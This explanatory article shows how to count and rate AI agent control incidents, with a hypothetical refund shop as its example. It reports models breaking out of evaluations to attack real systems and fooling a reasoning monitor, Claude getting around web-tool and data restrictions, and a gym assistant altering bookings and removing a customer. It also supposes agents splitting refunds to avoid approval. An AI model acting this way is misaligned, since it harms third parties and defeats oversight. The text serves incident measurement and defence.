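Nobody noticed these incidents as they happened. Anthropic found the first three by searching old transcripts. The search missed a fourth, from January, because its list of runs left out a group that also had internet access. Staff found that incident about seven months later, in August, while preparing material for METR. An incomplete inventory causes a similar error when it makes the shop's share of agents with an owner look too high.

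Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. This search found the same four incidents, in seven runs, and no others as severe. Willison (2026) quotes the exact figures from the July review. The table shows how much the apparent risk depends on the denominator.

| Runs in the denominator | Number | Runs with a break-in | Rate |
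|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity evaluations in the July review | 141,006 | 6 | 1 in 23,500 |
| Transcripts flagged in the wider scan | 9.2 million | 7 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| All transcripts in the wider scan | 481 million | 7 | 1 in 69 million |

The denominator of the lowest rate includes millions of runs in which the model had no internet connection and no reason to attack anything. The most useful denominator would be the number of runs in which a model had instructions to break into something and could reach the real internet. That number must be smaller than 481 million and may be smaller than 141,006, the number of runs in which Anthropic believed internet access was possible.

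The wider scan found all four known incidents, which is encouraging but weak evidence that it would find others. A scan that catches 47% of incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time. Anthropic also knew about all four when it designed the scan, and an unfamiliar kind of incident might be harder to find.

Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught the break-ins. Its new real-time monitors caught this behaviour reliably, and the classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of the three main incidents. A monitor that reads the model's written reasoning missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. Anthropic already understood the incidents it used in these tests, so the results are weak evidence of how the monitors would handle a new incident. The missed case is more informative because it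 shows that a model's mistaken or biased account of its situation can also mislead the monitor.

Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it described them as closer to operational failures, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models had also interpreted evidence in a biased way and pursued their task recklessly. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. A database entry made in July under "configuration error" would have left out the models' behavior as a cause.

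Anthropic has since added a classifier that watches for attempts to leave a test environment. When it finds one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

In *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, Johnson (2026) reports similar incidents at other companies, including Google and Meta. Johnson also reports that many of the AI companies' own researchers think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have occurred over the summer. This is an opinion and not a count, but it suggests that insiders do not trust the number of known incidents.

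None of these rates applies to the refund agent, because the models were instructed to attack and ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that customers get. However, an evaluation usually leaves a complete, searchable transcript, while a shop may have deleted the emails that explain what its agent did.

### Unintended actions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes four kinds of unintended behaviour during ordinary tasks. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form that it should not have, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its web-reading tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic considers the impact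 minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the break-ins.

According to a Korean summary of the report, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들* (2026), the cases Anthropic describes in detail arose during harmless work such as web searches, scientific analysis and filling in forms. In most of them, Claude could not finish the task as given and worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. The shop's agent could do the same by splitting a $300 refund into two payments to stay under the limit.

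The shop could measure this tendency by having a reviewer note, each time a control blocks the agent, whether it stops, asks for help, or tries a forbidden route to the same result. If controls block the agent 50 times in a month and it tries a forbidden route after 10 of those blocks, the workaround rate is 20%. A rising rate would be a warning even if every workaround failed.

In these cases, some instructions didn't make clear which websites and actions were allowed, and the technical limits had gaps that the model could find. According to the Korean summary, Anthropic thinks clearer instructions might have prevented some of the failures, but also that vague tasks come up every day in real use. The company switched off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it had checked its security and monitoring.

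Anthropic notified each government agency involved. It does not name the organisations and leaves out some details of each case, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. This is a sensible precaution, but outsiders will find it hard to check how long each action went unnoticed.

A daily count of forms submitted to outside websites could have given a warning in the case of the sensitive form. The count should be zero in an evaluation that needs only reading. A ban on submitting any forms is also easier to enforce than "don't submit anything sensitive", because software can recognise a submission but can't always tell whether it is sensitive.

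### The gym booking in Australia

The incidents described so far all come from evaluations and internal use. In August 2026, ABC News in Australia reported one from ordinary use. Someone had asked an AI assistant to book gym classes, and it altered the booking system without approval so that it could reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal.

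The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) treats the case as an example of specification gaming, in which an agent achieves the literal goal in a way that conflicts with what the user meant. A measure of task success would have counted this as a success, because the user got the classes. If someone had first run the assistant on a copy of a booking system, the protected-record check that testers use for side effects would have caught the change to the other customer's place.

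The gym could also have searched daily for bookings made further ahead than its rules allowed, and any result would have indicated a problem. The failed control was probably the gym's, since its system accepted a change that its rules did not allow. The user's side lacked an approval step before changes that affect other people. ASD advises users to review and approve what their agents do, and software developers to look for vulnerabilities. It does not explain who first noticed the changes or how long that took.

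Cases like this will be hard to count, because the victim may not know an agent was involved. Staufer and colleagues found that the developers of only 7 of the 30 agents publish stable identifiers that let a website recognise the agent. Six agents explicitly present themselves as ordinary browsers. A gym that sees a strange booking may therefore blame a customer or a software bug, and the incident would then be missing from statistics on agents.

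### What counts as a control incident

In October 2026, NIST, NSA (the US government's main signals intelligence agency) and CISA (its main civilian cybersecurity agency) published common definitions for such events in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). The document also contains ten voluntary practices for preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting incidents. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but may also apply to deployers.

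A control incident occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These safeguards can be explicit or implicit, but they must define the scope of the task or ensure human oversight. "Uninstructed" means neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to act. A near miss is an event that presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

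The agencies classify injected instructions separately because the action comes from the attacker rather than the agent. Control incidents are defined by their cause, the agent, and cybersecurity incidents by their target, a system or its information. An incident can therefore be both, as when an agent under evaluation breaks into another company's computers on its own initiative. The table applies these definitions to the shop.

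| Event | Probable class |
|---|---|
| Hidden text in an e-mail makes the agent refund $150 to a stranger | Cybersecurity incident |
| The agent splits a $300 refund in two, unprompted, to avoid the approval step | Control incident, if "significant" |
| The agent tries to split the refund, but the payment service refuses | Near miss |
| An employee sets the limit to $2,000 by mistake, and the agent pays $500 as instructed | Neither |

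Separating the first two events helps the shop choose a remedy. It could guard against injections by keeping untrusted text away from the payment tool, and against split refunds by having the payment service total the refunds on each order. The distinction also stops a company from blaming an attacker for something its agent did on its own. But the shop loses money in both cases, and if it published only its control incidents, it would leave out every successful attack.

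The shop can't always tell the two apart. If it has kept the payment record but deleted the customer's e-mail, nobody can check whether the e-mail contained hidden instructions. The gym case is also hard to classify, because the rule on advance bookings was the gym's, not the assistant's operator's. The case counts as a control incident only if respecting other people's rules was an implicit limit on the task. Most users would surely say it was, but the definition is open to interpretation.

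The largest gap is the lack of common severity scores for incidents. The agencies advise organisations to set up their own scores and list common ones as an area for future work. Until common scores exist, a $210 refund and a break-in at another company could each count as one incident, or one organisation could dismiss an incident as insignificant when another would report it. The shop can reduce this problem by publishing the money lost, the number of people affected and whether staff could undo the action.

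Several of the practices address failures from the summer. The agencies recommend clearly stating the task's scope and limits, restricting network access to an approved list, and limiting communication between agents to intended channels. They also recommend giving affected outsiders a way to report incidents. Compliance remains voluntary for companies. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists further work on collecting evidence, sharing incident information, and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users.

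### From a count to a rate

Even with agreed definitions, the number of incidents depends on much more than how well an agent behaves. Roughly:

reported incidents = runs × share with access × harmful rate × chance of detection

A run has "access" if the agent could have caused this kind of harm during it, and the harmful rate is the share of those runs in which it did. The formula assumes the organisation reports everything it detects.

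Suppose two vendors sell refund agents. Vendor A reports 2 incidents and vendor B reports 9.

| | Vendor A | Vendor B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported incidents | 2 | 9 |
| Runs | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Share of runs that could pay refunds | 100% | 50% |
| Chance of detection | 20% | 90% |
| Estimated harmful rate | 0.1% | 0.02% |

Vendor B reported more than four times as many incidents as vendor A, but its estimated rate is a fifth of vendor A's. This comparison is uncertain because the counts are small. The 95% range is about 0.012% to 0.36% for vendor A and 0.009% to 0.038% for vendor B, so the two could have the same rate. The ranges would be wider if they included the uncertainty about detection.

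A count of zero needs the same correction. If *n* runs produce no known incident and the chance of detecting one is *d*, the 95% limit of about 3 ÷ *n* from the attack tests becomes:

3 ÷ (*n* × *d*)

If the shop's monitor catches 95% of bad runs and a month of 10,000 requests passes without an alarm, the shop can rule out a bad-run rate above about 0.03%, or 3 bad runs. If the shop relies on customer complaints, which reveal only 10% of bad runs, it can only rule out a rate above 0.3%, or 30 bad runs. The shop can estimate *d*, the share of bad runs it detects, by staging incidents.

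The unit of a reported rate also matters. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, by hugobowne, reports that Anthropic's monitoring found Claude Mythos Preview circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. That figure includes only the cases the monitoring caught. A completion is one model response, and an agent may need dozens for one task. If a task takes 50 completions, each with the same independent risk, a rate of 0.01% per completion means about 0.5% per task. The shop would have to do the same multiplication before comparing the figure with its own rate per request.

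Rates also depend on runs being roughly independent, which they were not at Hugging Face. The 700 attackers were 3.5% of the agents if OpenAI launched 20,000 and 1.4% if it launched 50,000, but they were 58% of the roughly 1,200 agents that used the message board. Neither of the lower figures would predict what happens when another group of agents finds a way to communicate, and the July experiment is only a single observation of that.

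Published incident counts can make developers that disclose more look less safe. Staufer and colleagues list known incidents or security concerns for 8 of their 30 agents. One of these is Claude Code, the only agent for which they found information on all eight safety fields. It may have had more problems than the others, or its developer and outside researchers may have looked harder and published more. A buyer who chose an agent because it had no known incidents could end up with one that nobody had examined.

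Near misses can help because they are usually more common than incidents. If the payment service blocks 40 attempts to split a refund in one month and 10 in the next, with similar traffic and the same logging, the shop has reasonable evidence of an improvement, even if it lost no money in either month. The shop shouldn't set staff a target for reducing near misses, though, because the easiest way to meet it would be to stop recording them.

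A useful incident report from the shop might read: "In November, the agent handled 10,000 requests and could pay refunds in all of them. We found two control incidents costing $180 in total, one successful injection, and seven near misses. In a drill the same month, staff detected eight of ten staged incidents within a day."
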